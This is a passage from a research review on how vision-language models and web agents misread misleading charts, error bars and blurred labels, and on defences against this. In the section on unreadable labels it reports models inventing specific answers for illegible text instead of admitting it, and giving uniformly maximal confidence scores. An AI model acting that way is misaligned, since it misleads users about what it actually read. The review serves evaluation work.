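This test has two weaknesses. It does not check whether the model read the ordinary chart correctly in the first place, and it can miss errors that go in both directions. An upside-down axis makes rising lines seem to fall and falling lines seem to rise, so the shifts partly cancel out. Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models*, an extended version of the experiment, therefore calculated the correct answer to each question from the data and introduced a Deception Score:

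Deception Score = (1/N) × Σ (|Mᵢ − Gᵢ| − |Oᵢ − Gᵢ|)

N is the number of pairs, Gᵢ is the correct answer for pair i, Oᵢ is the model's answer for the ordinary chart and Mᵢ is its answer for the misleading one. If the correct answer is 3 and the model answers 4 for the ordinary chart and 6 for the misleading one, the pair adds 3 − 1 = 2. The score is zero if the misleading design adds no error on average.

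The 2026 version also added maps with misleading colours, combined two designs into one, and used mostly different models. Some of these maps use shades too similar to tell apart, some use a rainbow of colours, and some use shades in no sensible order. The table shows how many of the ten models in each version shifted their answers significantly.

| Design | Models affected, 2025 | Models affected, 2026 | Deception Scores, 2026 |
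|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 10 | 8 | 0.18 to 2.61 |
| Cut axis | 7 | 7 | −0.09 to 0.66 |
| Aspect ratio | 9 | 1 | −0.07 to 0.30 |
| Two vertical axes | 5 | 5 | −0.17 to 0.25 |
| Unsuitable chart type | 3 and 8 (two separate designs) | 6 | −0.17 to 1.80 |
| Misleading colours on maps | Not tested | 6 | −0.15 to 0.41 |

Inverted axes caused by far the largest errors. For eight of the ten models in the 2026 version, they moved answers an average of about two or more steps further from the truth on a seven-point scale. In a summary, an error of this kind turns "rose moderately" into "fell moderately". Cut axes affected as many models in 2026 as in 2025, but added less than one step of error in every case.

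Gemini 2.5 Pro was misled less than the other commercial models in both versions. In 2025, three designs changed its answers (the inverted axis, the cut axis and the aspect ratio), compared with six for each of the other commercial models. It identified the inversion in 79 of 100 charts with an inverted axis, while none of the open models mentioned it. In 2026, its overall Deception Score was 0.099, the lowest of the ten models, compared with 0.502 for GPT-4o. It did worst on colour, scoring 0.37.

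Results for some designs differ between the two versions, even for the same model. In the 2025 version, a cut axis had a very clear effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the 2026 version it had none. Aspect ratio affected nine of ten models in the first version and only GPT-4o in the second. The 2026 set contains new variants of the misleading charts, and details of the drawings and questions may matter as much as the type of design. A model that reads cut axes correctly in one test may therefore misread another chart with a cut axis.

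Larger models were not misled less either. The Qwen3-VL models with 8 and 32 billion parameters both had overall scores above 0.6, while the smallest, with 2 billion, scored 0.251. The smallest model probably did not read the charts better. On cut axes it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair, which produces a score of zero whether or not the answer is right.

### Whether the same designs mislead people

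People misread these charts too. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 models from 2023 and 2024 with published results for people on two tests. On the first, people answered 80% of the questions about ordinary charts correctly and 39% of those about misleading ones, while the models answered 52% and 24% correctly. On the second, people's accuracy fell from 89% to 49% and the models' from 48% to 22%. People were more accurate than the models, but misleading designs cut the accuracy of both by about half.

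Models and people differ in which designs mislead them most. On charts with two vertical axes, people answered 16% of questions correctly, compared with 36% for models. Models did worst on charts that represent values as areas, answering 7% correctly, compared with 92% for people. These averages come from partly different sets of charts, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Both models and people had trouble with charts that use 3D effects.

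Cut axes seem to affect people and AI models similarly. In an earlier experiment, Lauer and O'Brien asked people to rate on a six-point scale how large a difference looked, using four pairs of charts that each showed the same data in an ordinary and a misleading form. Tonglet and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 19 models. On average, the models' ratings shifted by about as much as people's, and the shifts were statistically significant for cut axes on both bar and line charts. The line chart result matters because British guidance for official statistics permits cut axes on line charts. However, the experiment used only four pairs of charts, so it gives a first indication at most.

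The designs that mislead people only partly overlap with those that mislead models, so a person who checks a summary against the chart will catch some of the model's errors, such as those about areas. They are less likely to catch a difference exaggerated by a truncated axis, because that design misleads people too.

### From a misread chart to a wrong action

The models in these experiments have newer successors, including GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models than these experiments did, up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and also measured what a model does after reading a chart. Thirteen models worked as web agents, operating a browser to complete tasks. Each task had a page with instructions, a dashboard with a chart and a form for choosing an action, such as which region should get a priority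 review. The two tasks in each of the 140 pairs differed only in the chart.

With ordinary charts the agents chose the right action in 77.4% of tasks on average, and with misleading charts in 43.2%.

| Model | Success with ordinary charts | Success with misleading charts | Share of solved tasks that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% | 41.0% |
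| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 36.4% | 59.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% | 43.5% |

The last column covers tasks that the model solved with the ordinary chart but failed with the misleading one. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well with ordinary charts, but the misleading ones affected GPT-5.5 much more. A model's results on ordinary charts are therefore a poor guide to how it will handle misleading ones.

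Agents sometimes succeed or fail by luck, so some tasks would turn out differently even if the chart stayed the same. Luck should produce changes in both directions. The published averages imply that agents succeeded only with the ordinary chart in about 38% of cases and only with the misleading chart in about 4%, so chance can account for only a small part of the drop.

Most of the errors matched the false impression that the chart gave. Each form offered the right action, an action that fit the false impression, and an irrelevant one. Of the agent's 689 failures on tasks it had solved with the ordinary chart, it chose the action that fit the false impression in 616 (89%), chose the irrelevant action in 25, and ran out of steps in 48. An official who received one of those 616 answers would see a plausible recommendation that matches what the chart seems to show at first glance.

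Agents sometimes corrected their own mistakes. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater as the larger source, then wrote down the two values (41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater) and changed its choice before submitting the form. The example shows that writing out the values can correct a first impression, but Li and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

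The 34-point drop applies to charts with a clear misleading feature and a plausible path to a wrong decision, which the researchers picked from a pool of 508 that earlier studies had collected. Most charts in official reports are probably not of this kind, so the drop doesn't mean that models get a third more of real charts wrong.

Models also have trouble recognising misleading charts when nobody tells them to be suspicious. Seto and colleagues gave misleading charts and corrected versions, with a neutral prompt, to the three models that had beaten people on their chart-reading test. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, but all three were poor at saying whether and how a chart was misleading. A model can therefore read ordinary charts better than the average person and still fail to warn its user about a bad one. None of these experiments includes GPT-6, Gemini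 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that newer models may do better, but on the latest evidence even the best model failed two in five of the tasks it could otherwise solve.

### Defences and how well they work

Adding a warning to the prompt is the simplest defence, but it helps little. When Tonglet and colleagues told three small open models exactly which flaw a chart had, accuracy rose by at most 4.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In practice, users would not know the flaw, so their warnings would probably help even less. Li and colleagues gave six commercial models a general warning about misleading charts, and their average success rate rose from 40.8% to 45.6%. GPT-5.5 improved considerably, while some of the others got worse.

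A longer set of instructions for checking the evidence in charts did no better. Li and colleagues gave the instructions to an agent running on GPT-5.4, which completed 60 of the 140 tasks with misleading charts, compared with 57 without them. The agent completed 20 tasks that it had failed without the instructions, but failed 17 that it had completed without them, a difference well within chance.

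In the most effective method that Tonglet and colleagues tried, the model first copies the chart's values into a table, and a language model then answers from the table alone. This raised accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points. A table has no axis to truncate or invert, so those designs lose their effect. The gain disappeared when the researchers supplied the original chart along with the table, because the models relied on the chart and neglected the table.

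The table method lowered accuracy on ordinary charts for two of the three models, by up to 8.5 points, because copying errors remove or change some of the values. A model that gained 19.6 points on misleading charts and lost 8.5 on ordinary ones would be more accurate overall only if more than about 30% of the charts were misleading. The share is probably much lower in most collections of official or scientific figures. Some designs, especially inverted axes, 3D effects and double axes, also interfere with the copying.

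Redrawing the chart avoids most of this drawback. A language model writes code that plots the extracted table with standard settings, and the new chart replaces the old one. Two of the three models improved significantly on misleading charts, though by less than with the table alone, and none got significantly worse on ordinary ones. The code failed for about a fifth of scatter plots and stacked bar charts, so the model had to use the original for those. The method doesn't support maps, so it can't correct their misleading colours.

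For their 2026 version, Mahbub and colleagues tested a defence that keeps the original image. One copy of the model writes a structured description of the chart, covering its data, the range and direction of its axes, and any unusual features. A second copy answers the question using both the description and the image. The Deception Score fell for eight of ten models, for example from 0.502 to 0.255 for GPT-4o and from 0.099 to 0.024 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen3-VL model.

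This seems to conflict with the finding that a table does not help if the model can still see the chart. But the description can include more than a table, such as a note that an axis runs upside down, and several of the models were stronger. The form the first copy fills in also has an optional field for visual warnings. The prompt never mentions deception, but that field may lead the model to look for problems it would otherwise ignore.

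With this defence, GPT-4o's score for inverted axes fell only from 1.97 to 1.35, so its answers were still more than one step further from the truth. Mahbub and colleagues compared the descriptions and answers of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 50 misleading charts and found two ways the defence failed. Sometimes the description was wrong, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed a cut axis but recorded the wrong value for Russia. In other cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly described the axis as inverted but still reported the trend as it appeared in the picture.

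## Uncertainty bands and unreadable details

A summary can give every value in a chart correctly and still make an official too sure of them if it leaves out the error bars or misinterprets them. A model may also answer when it can't read part of the image, and the user learns this only if the model reports it. Researchers have measured how often models report that a label is unreadable. There is much less evidence on how well models interpret error bars.

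### What a bar or band can stand for

The length of an error bar depends heavily on which measure it shows. *Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, 2007) uses an example with three measurements, 28.7, 38.7 and 52.6, whose mean is 40.0. The table shows where a bar around that mean would end for four common measures.

| Measure | What it describes | Ends of the bar |
|---|---|---|
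| Range | The lowest and highest measurements | 28.7 to 52.6 |
| Standard deviation | How far single measurements typically lie from the mean | 28.0 to 52.0 |
| Standard error | How precisely the study has estimated the mean | 33.1 to 46.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | A range built so that 95% of such ranges contain the true mean | 10.2 to 69.8 |

The standard deviation here is 12.0, and the standard error is 12.0 / √3, or 6.9. The confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side because three measurements give only a rough idea of the spread. With ten or more measurements, it would extend about two. If the researchers had taken 30 measurements and found the same standard deviation, the bar showing it would still run from 28 to 52, but the confidence interval would run only from 35.5 to 44.5.

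According to *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics*, one standard error on each side of the mean gives a 68% interval in large samples and a 58% interval with three measurements. A model that mistakes a standard error bar for a 95% interval therefore makes a result look at least twice as precise as it is.

Confusing a standard error with a standard deviation can distort a literature review or mislead a patient. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes bars of 1.96 standard errors, which show the uncertainty in a group's mean, from bars of 1.96 standard deviations, which show where most individual outcomes fall. Suppose 100 patients improve by an average of 10 points on a pain scale, with a standard deviation of 20. The 95% interval for the mean runs from about 6 to 14, but most individual outcomes fall between about −29 and 49. A summary saying that patients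 can expect to improve by 6 to 14 points would be badly wrong. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, about three in ten patients got worse.

Correll and Harrison (2025), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and an Atheist Walk Into an Error Bar*, complain that scientific papers habitually fail to state which measure an error bar shows. Readers tend to guess. In *Revealing undergraduate biology students' conception of variability and error bars within graphing*, students explained the error bars on a chart that did not identify them. They mentioned standard deviations in 27% of the answers, standard errors in 6% and confidence intervals in 2%. A careful summary of such a chart would say that the type of bar is unknown.

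The band around a forecast may show the results of different policies rather than statistical error. Suppose a climate chart shows warming of between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees by 2100, where the lower edge assumes rapid cuts in emissions and the upper edge assumes none. The middle of that band is not necessarily the most likely outcome. A summary that gives "3 degrees, plus or minus 1.5" misrepresents the effect of policy choices as measurement error.

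The cone on a hurricane map shows the likely path of the storm's centre, so dangerous winds can reach places outside it. According to *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), people tend to misunderstand the cone. A model would make the same mistake as many human readers if it told a mayor that the town is safe because it lies outside the cone. Journalists in the study discussed alternatives, such as colouring each area by its probability of hurricane-force winds or drawing the paths from 1,000 simulations.

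### When two intervals overlap

Readers often use error bars to judge whether two groups differ. Suppose two independent groups have means of 50 and 56, each with a standard error of 2. The 95% intervals extend 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 to each side of the mean, so they run from 46.1 to 53.9 and from 52.1 to 59.9. A summary might wrongly conclude from the overlap that the groups do not differ.

That is wrong, because what matters is the uncertainty in the difference. For independent groups, its standard error is

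√(2² + 2²) = 2.83.

The observed difference of 6 is 2.12 times this standard error. If the groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), below the usual 5% threshold. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 11.5. A correct summary would report that the second group scored higher but the true difference could be very small.

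Checking for overlap is misleading because it adds the two margins of error in full, as if both estimates were likely to be far off in opposite directions at once. With standard errors of 2, the 95% intervals overlap whenever the estimates differ by less than 7.8, but the difference is statistically significant from about 5.5 upwards. A reader who checks for overlap would mistake anything between those two values for "no difference". Cumming and colleagues offer a better rule for groups of ten or more measurements, which is that p is about 0.05 when 95% intervals overlap by half the length of one arm. The intervals in the example overlap by slightly less than that.

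The same data can also lead readers to opposite conclusions depending on which error bars the designer chose. Standard error bars for these groups would run from 48 to 52 and from 54 to 58, leaving a clear gap. But a gap between standard error bars does not prove a difference either. If the means were 50 and 55, the bars still would not touch, but p would be about 0.08.

None of these rules holds when a study measures the same people twice, because the errors in the two means are then usually correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference in the example falls from 2.83 to 1.26. A difference of 3 would then be significant, even though the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

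Trained researchers also misread error bars. *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars* (2005) reports a study in which 473 researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine adjusted a figure until they judged two means to be only just significantly different. Many had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to statistical significance. They did not properly distinguish standard errors from confidence intervals, or see why it matters whether the two means are independent.

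Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians. Misunderstandings were common in every group, and experience did not reliably help. Such mistakes also matter for policy. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a paper on surveys of maternal and child health, warns that people sometimes compare survey results by checking whether confidence intervals overlap, and can miss a significant difference as a result. The national survey reports it describes rarely give confidence intervals in the main text, and many print them only in an appendix. A model that sees only a chart from the main text of such a report will usually have no interval to report.

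A non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect, and the wording of a summary can affect how many readers think it does. Lytsy and colleagues describe research in which 39% of students made this mistake when they saw the result as a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval. A summary that gives the interval may therefore mislead fewer readers than one that says "not significant".

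Language models learn from text that contains all these mistakes. According to Correll and Harrison, that text includes textbooks. The training text also contains correct explanations, so only testing a model can show which it will repeat.

### The missing tests of uncertainty graphics

Searches of arXiv found no studies that measure how accurately models read error bars, forest plots, fan charts or forecast cones. Medical and climate journals may contain some, but there is currently no good estimate of how often models misread uncertainty bands or leave them out of summaries.

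The gap matters most for forest plots, which many medical reviews use to show their main result. Each row marks one study's estimate, with a horizontal line for its confidence interval, and a vertical line marks no effect. Many forest plots show hazard ratios, which compare how quickly an event such as death occurs in two groups. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If an interval runs from 0.72 to 0.99 and a model reads the upper end as 1.01, a statistically significant benefit becomes non-significant. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026) proposes a framework for using multimodal models to extract hazard ratios from forest plots, but does not test how well it works.

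The closest study to a direct test is *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (Shao, Shan and colleagues, 2025). It repeated published experiments with GPT-4V, an early multimodal model from OpenAI, in place of the human participants. It then compared the model's opinions with people's, such as ratings of how readable a chart was or how confident a participant felt. One experiment dealt with ways of showing uncertainty. In another, which used a scale from 0 to 100, most human ratings fell between 45 and 90 and most of the model's between 70 and 85. Even perfect agreement on such ratings would not show that a model can read where an interval ends.

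General chart scores do not show whether models preserve uncertainty, because benchmarks rarely test for it. A direct test could show a model the two groups from the example above twice, with a caption that calls the bars standard errors the first time and 95% intervals the second. The picture would be identical, but the correct conclusion would change. With 95% intervals from 48 to 52 and from 54 to 58, p would be far below 0.001.

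### Labels that nobody can read

The evidence is better on whether models report that they cannot read something. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SciFigBench from 250 figures (99 bar charts, 99 line charts and 52 pie charts) in 187 arXiv papers, mostly on machine learning and language processing. Some tests use false captions or questions with false premises, and others blur part of the figure.

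To prepare the blurred figures, the researchers used a program to locate the text in each image, and GPT-4o proposed two kinds of labels to blur. A label was unrecoverable if nothing else in the figure revealed it, such as the name of one dataset under a group of bars. It was inferable if a reader could work it out from the rest of the figure, such as a number printed on a bar whose height can be judged from the axis. The researchers greyed out and blurred the text until it was illegible, and human annotators confirmed or replaced each choice. This produced 228 figures with an unrecoverable label and 215 with an inferable one.

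Eight models answered a direct question about each blurred label, such as what the second legend entry is, and wrote an open description of each blurred figure. The prompts did not hint at a problem with the image. GPT-4o then judged whether each response noted that something was unreadable, whether it gave a specific answer, and whether that answer was correct. A response could note the problem and still give an answer, for instance by saying that the label is obscured but seems to be a certain word.

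The table shows five of the eight models. The description scores are for the original figures, out of 100.

| Model | Description score | Admitted an unrecoverable label when asked directly | Admitted it in an open description | Correct share of answers about inferable labels, asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 59% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 23% | 59% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 80.8 | 15% | 13% | 29% |
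| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8% | 2% | 14% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 2% | 15% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 described clear figures almost equally well. Their scores differed by 1.4 points, equivalent to one major factual error in every five bar charts, since each such error lowers the score for a chart by about 7 points. When a label was unrecoverable, Gemini's response mentioned the problem in 71% of cases and GPT-5.2's in 8%. An organisation that compared only their descriptions of clear figures would have missed this difference.

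GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of cases. When the researchers blurred the label "Academic Funding" in one chart, it answered "Customer Support", which appeared nowhere in the figure. Across the eight models, only 5% to 14% of the answers about unrecoverable labels were correct.

Refusing to answer whenever text is blurred would not be ideal. GPT-5.2 got 59% of its answers about inferable labels right, because it could often work them out from the rest of the figure. But a reader may not be able to tell from the summary whether the model worked out a label or made it up.

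GPT-5.2 was much better at declining questions about information that a chart does not contain, such as a p-value or a sample size. It scored 0.92 out of 1 on these, close to Gemini's 0.95. However, the prompt for those questions included an instruction to say clearly if something was not in the figure. A similar instruction about unreadable text might have raised GPT-5.2's 8% rate on such text, but the benchmark did not include one.

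### Why a direct question can draw fewer admissions

GPT-5.2 mentioned that a label was illegible in 23% of its open descriptions but only 8% of its answers to direct questions. Oamen and colleagues attribute this difference to training. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters may find a definite answer more helpful than one that says a label is illegible. A description can mention an illegible label and still be useful because it covers many other features of the chart, whereas a direct question asks only for the fact that the model can't read.

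This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and the results for the other models do not fit it well. At least six of the other seven admitted the problem more often when asked directly, although most rarely did so either way. If training on ratings generally made models less likely to admit that text is unreadable when asked about it, more of them should show the same pattern. The opposite pattern may arise partly because a description can leave out the blurred label, which counts as neither an admission nor an invented answer, while a direct question about the label is harder to avoid.

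These results also call for caution because an AI model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. Human annotators checked its scores for the descriptions of clear figures, but the study reports no such check for blurred ones. In the descriptions, GPT-4o caught only 2 of the 30 cases in which people had flagged invented content. Gemini was not among the four models in that check, so its near tie with GPT-5.2 depends on GPT-4o's scoring alone. Scoring mistakes could explain part of the difference between GPT-5.2's 23% and 8%, since the tasks differed, but they are unlikely to explain a 63-point gap between two models that answered the same questions.

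The models' output limits also differed, at 16,000 tokens for Gemini and 2,048 for the others. If Gemini used the extra tokens to reason about the image, the comparison may overstate how much the two models differ under equal conditions.

The benchmark covers only three chart types, and the researchers blurred only text, not error bars, lines or data points. Completely illegible text is also easy to recognise as illegible. In a scanned report, a tick label may be just clear enough for a model to mistake a 3 for an 8, and these results do not show whether the model would mention any doubt. The tests date from March to May 2026 and do not include Claude or the current GPT-6 and Gemini 4 models.

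### Confidence scores and flags

Users can also ask a model for a confidence score to find out whether it is unsure. In an early pilot for *Do LLMs Have Visualization Literacy?* (2025), ChatGPT, used through its developer interface, always reported the highest level of confidence, whether its answer was right or wrong, so users could not rely on the scores to decide which values to check.

*PlotPick* (2026) describes a program that uses a multimodal model to turn scientific figures into tables of numbers. The model gives each figure a confidence score and marks uncertain values, which the program highlights next to the original figure. The developers did not test whether the score or the marks identify incorrect values.

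Such a test would compare the error rate among marked values with the rate among the rest. Suppose a model extracts 200 values, gets 20 of them wrong and marks 30 as uncertain. If the marks were random, about 3 of the 20 errors would be marked. If 15 were marked, a reviewer could find three quarters of the errors by checking only the marked values, which are 15% of the total. Without this comparison, a reviewer has no reason to trust unmarked values more than marked ones.

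Even useful marks can be lost before anyone acts on them. PlotPick omits both the marks and the confidence score when it exports numbers as a table, and keeps them only in its JSON export, a format meant mainly for other programs.

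## Whether errors lean toward the expected conclusion

Suppose a chart shows that nitrate in a river rose by 4% after nearby farms had to use less fertiliser. Most people would expect a fall. If a model misreads the chart, an error toward a fall does more harm than an equally large error in the other direction, because a reader who expects a fall has no reason to check it. Researchers have therefore asked whether models' errors lean toward the answer a model would give without the source, or toward what its user already believes.

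### Measuring the pull of an expectation

Let T be the value in the figure, P the value the model would give without seeing the figure, and R the model's reading. The ratio

(R − T) / (P − T)

measures how far the reading has moved from the figure toward the expectation. It is 0 when the model follows the figure and 1 when it follows the expectation. If the chart shows a 4% rise, the model expected a 6% fall and it reports a 1% rise, the ratio is (1 − 4) / (−6 − 4) = 0.3. A negative ratio means that the error went away from the expectation.

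A single misreading is little evidence of a lean, because any misreading must fall on one side or the other. Suppose one model reads four such charts as rises of 2%, 3%, 5% and 6%. Its ratios are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which average 0, so its errors are scattered. Another model reads the same charts as 2%, 3%, 3% and 2%. Its errors are just as large, but they are directional because its ratios average 0.15.

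The ratio becomes unstable when the expectation is close to the truth. If T is 4, P is 4.1 and R is 4.5, the ratio is 5, although the error is small and has little to do with the expectation. A researcher with many charts can avoid this by calculating a slope instead:

b = Σ (R − T)(P − T) / Σ (P − T)²

The slope is interpreted the same way as the ratio but gives more weight to charts where the figure and the expectation clearly differ. The expected value needs to be above the true value in some charts and below it in others. Otherwise, a model that reads every bar slightly low would seem to favour the expected value whenever that value was lower.

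An average of 0.3 can also come from two different patterns of error. One model might move every reading 30% of the way toward the expected value, while another might read seven charts in ten correctly and give the expected value for the rest. A spot check of a few charts would catch the second model more easily because its errors are larger.

Many tests ask for a name or a count, so a wrong answer can't be scored as, say, 30% of the way to the expected one. Instead, researchers measure how often wrong answers match the expected one and compare that rate with chance. If a question has four options and the expected answer is one of the three wrong ones, a model that picks a wrong answer at random will match it a third of the time.

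An expectation can come from the model's training, the text around the figure or what the user seems to want. The experiments with inverted axes found that misleading designs also push errors in one direction, but those errors come from the chart itself, and someone who had never seen it would not share the false impression.

### Old answers to changed charts

*CHARTOGRAPHER* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow the data shown in a chart or repeat an answer remembered from training. It took 440 questions about 321 charts from the ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum benchmarks and changed the data. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 converted each chart into a set of values and a program that draws them, compared the result with the original and revised it up to five times. People reviewed the difficult cases. Another program then made ten counterfactual charts from each original, with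 new values but the same layout and labels, and calculated the correct answers. The question stayed the same unless the new data made it impossible to answer.

Fifteen models answered the questions, seeing one chart at a time so that they could not copy an earlier answer. They also answered questions about a redrawn chart with the original data, to test whether redrawing alone causes errors. On ChartMuseum, the nine proprietary models averaged 56.7% on the original charts, 57.1% on the redrawn ones and 44.7% on those with changed data. Redrawing therefore barely changed the average, while changing the data lowered it by about 12 points.

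The researchers then looked only at charts where a model had answered correctly on the original version. They counted a wrong answer on the changed version as a stale prediction if it repeated the original answer.

| Benchmark | Models | Right | Wrong in a new way | Stale | Stale share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | Proprietary | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 7% |
| ChartQA | Open | 85.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 16% |
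| CharXiv | Proprietary | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% | 22% |
| CharXiv | Open | 47.3% | 37.8% | 14.9% | 28% |
| ChartMuseum | Proprietary | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% | 22% |
| ChartMuseum | Open | 41.0% | 43.2% | 15.8% | 27% |

On altered ChartMuseum charts, about a fifth of the proprietary models' failures repeated the answer from the original chart. The rate of these stale answers was 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9.1% for GPT-5.4 and 13.5% for the older GPT-4o. Failures of all kinds were most common on questions that a reader answers by eye. The proprietary models got 78.7% of the altered charts right when the answer was in the chart's text, but 46.0% when it depended on the visual marks alone.

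One ChartMuseum chart shows the ages at which people take up various activities, with a red band for each activity that counts as a waste of time. The question is which of these wastes of time lasts longest, and in the original chart the answer is watching television. In one altered version, a different activity lasts longest, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all still answered television. GPT-5.4 repeated its explanation for the original chart almost word for word.

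These answers look like memories of the original chart, but at least three other explanations fit. The models may never have seen that chart but may have learned from other training data that people watch television for most of their lives, in which case the answers would still reflect an expectation from training. They may have compared the bands badly, since the altered chart has a similar overall shape and does not mark where each band ends. Or they may have given the old answer by chance. If a chart shows only three red activities and the right one has changed, a model that picks one of the two wrong activities at random will repeat the old answer half the time.

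Some failures would also have happened without any change to the data. The 15 models gave 959 correct answers to the original ChartMuseum questions, but 215 of these (22%) became wrong when the chart was redrawn with the same data. On the same basis, about 45% of the answers to the altered charts were wrong. So up to half of the failures may reflect lucky first answers or sensitivity to a small change in the drawing. When Jiang and colleagues ran five GPT models twice more, 67% of the failures recurred in both runs, though not always on the same altered version.

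The researchers also had a language model score, from 0 to 100, how much a model's explanation of each altered chart reused specific claims from its explanation of the original. Scores averaged 86 to 89 for stale predictions and 58 to 66 for other wrong answers. This gap is weaker evidence of memory than it seems, because two explanations that argue for the same answer tend to make the same claims. Jiang and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot separate memorisation from random variation, harder charts or ordinary misreading.

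The count of stale predictions also leaves out answers that move only part of the way back to the old value. In one chart of parliamentary seats, the correct answer changes from 47 to 72, and all the models shown for this example in the paper answered 72. If a model had answered 60, it would have moved about half of the way back to 47 (a ratio of 0.48), but the study would have counted this as a new error, not a stale prediction. The 9.4% could therefore understate the pull of expectations because it excludes partial errors, or overstate the role of memory because chance and misreading add to it.

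### Familiar objects and reversed arrows

The evidence that training can override what an image shows is clearer for pictures of familiar things. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known subjects, such as by giving a chicken a third leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked neutral questions such as how many legs the animal has. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched what someone would say from general knowledge. About nine in ten errors were therefore the expected answer.

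Two further tests support the view that recognising the subject caused the errors. Accuracy rose by 21 points when the researchers removed the background and fell by 2 to 6 points when they added the subject's name to the image. Chart titles usually include the subject, so a model can roughly predict the shape of a line from a title such as "unemployment during the 2020 lockdown".

Vo and colleagues also found errors that lean toward a pattern within the image itself. They drew grids in which the number of dots or strokes per cell follows a regular pattern, then changed one cell. The models often answered as if that cell fitted the pattern. A chart with one unusual year in a steady series poses a similar problem, and that year is often the one an official most needs to know about. The experiment did not include charts, so it is unknown how often models describe such a year as if it fitted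 the series.

The models in that study are more than a year old, and a picture of a three-legged chicken is an unusual thing to ask about. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 4,500 images of scenes that are rare but possible. They first asked each model the question without the image and took its answer as the expected one. P should be measured this way because the expected answer differs between models. The six models they compared on this point gave the same answer without an image less than 80% of the time.

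The researchers set aside questions that a model got right without the image. On the rest, GPT-5.5 repeated its original wrong answer after seeing the image in 26.0% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 28.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30.4%. These models gave wrong answers in 30% to 34% of cases, so nearly nine in ten of their errors repeated the answer they had given without the image. With four options per question, random errors would match that answer a third of the time.

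Models were most likely to give the expected answer instead of the one shown when the questions were scientific or mathematical. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum whose correct answer is 114. Asked what the boy wrote, most of the models answered 114. Summarising a report also requires stating what a figure shows, even when it looks wrong. A model that silently corrects an error in the figure hides that error from the reader.

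In Ma and colleagues' tests of the InternVL3.5 family, the share of retained answers fell from 51.5% for the smallest model to 30.0% for the largest, although the improvement was less consistent within some types of question. These totals are more encouraging than their conclusion that larger models do not solve the problem. In the one model where they compared methods, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the share from 42.7% to 47.7%.

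Software diagrams are closer to charts than photographs are, because their meaning depends on notation. Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo (2026), in *Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation*, used class diagrams, in which boxes stand for types and arrows for the relations between them. An arrow from "Dog" to "Animal" means a dog is a kind of animal. The researchers reversed only the arrow and asked the same kind of question about the relation.

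| Models | Accuracy with the expected arrow | Accuracy with the reversed arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Four InternVL3.5 and four Qwen3 models | 33.5 points higher on average | 33.5 points lower on average |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 91.1% |

GPT-5.4 followed the arrow equally well in both cases. But when the diagram had three boxes and both arrows ran the wrong way, its accuracy fell to 86.1% and GPT-5.4 Mini's fell to 65.4%. Part of this drop may come from the extra box, since the correct diagrams used for comparison had only two. Among the open models, accuracy fell by about 50 points for relations where the names create a strong expectation, such as kinds of animal, and by only 8 points for the relation where the expectation was weakest.

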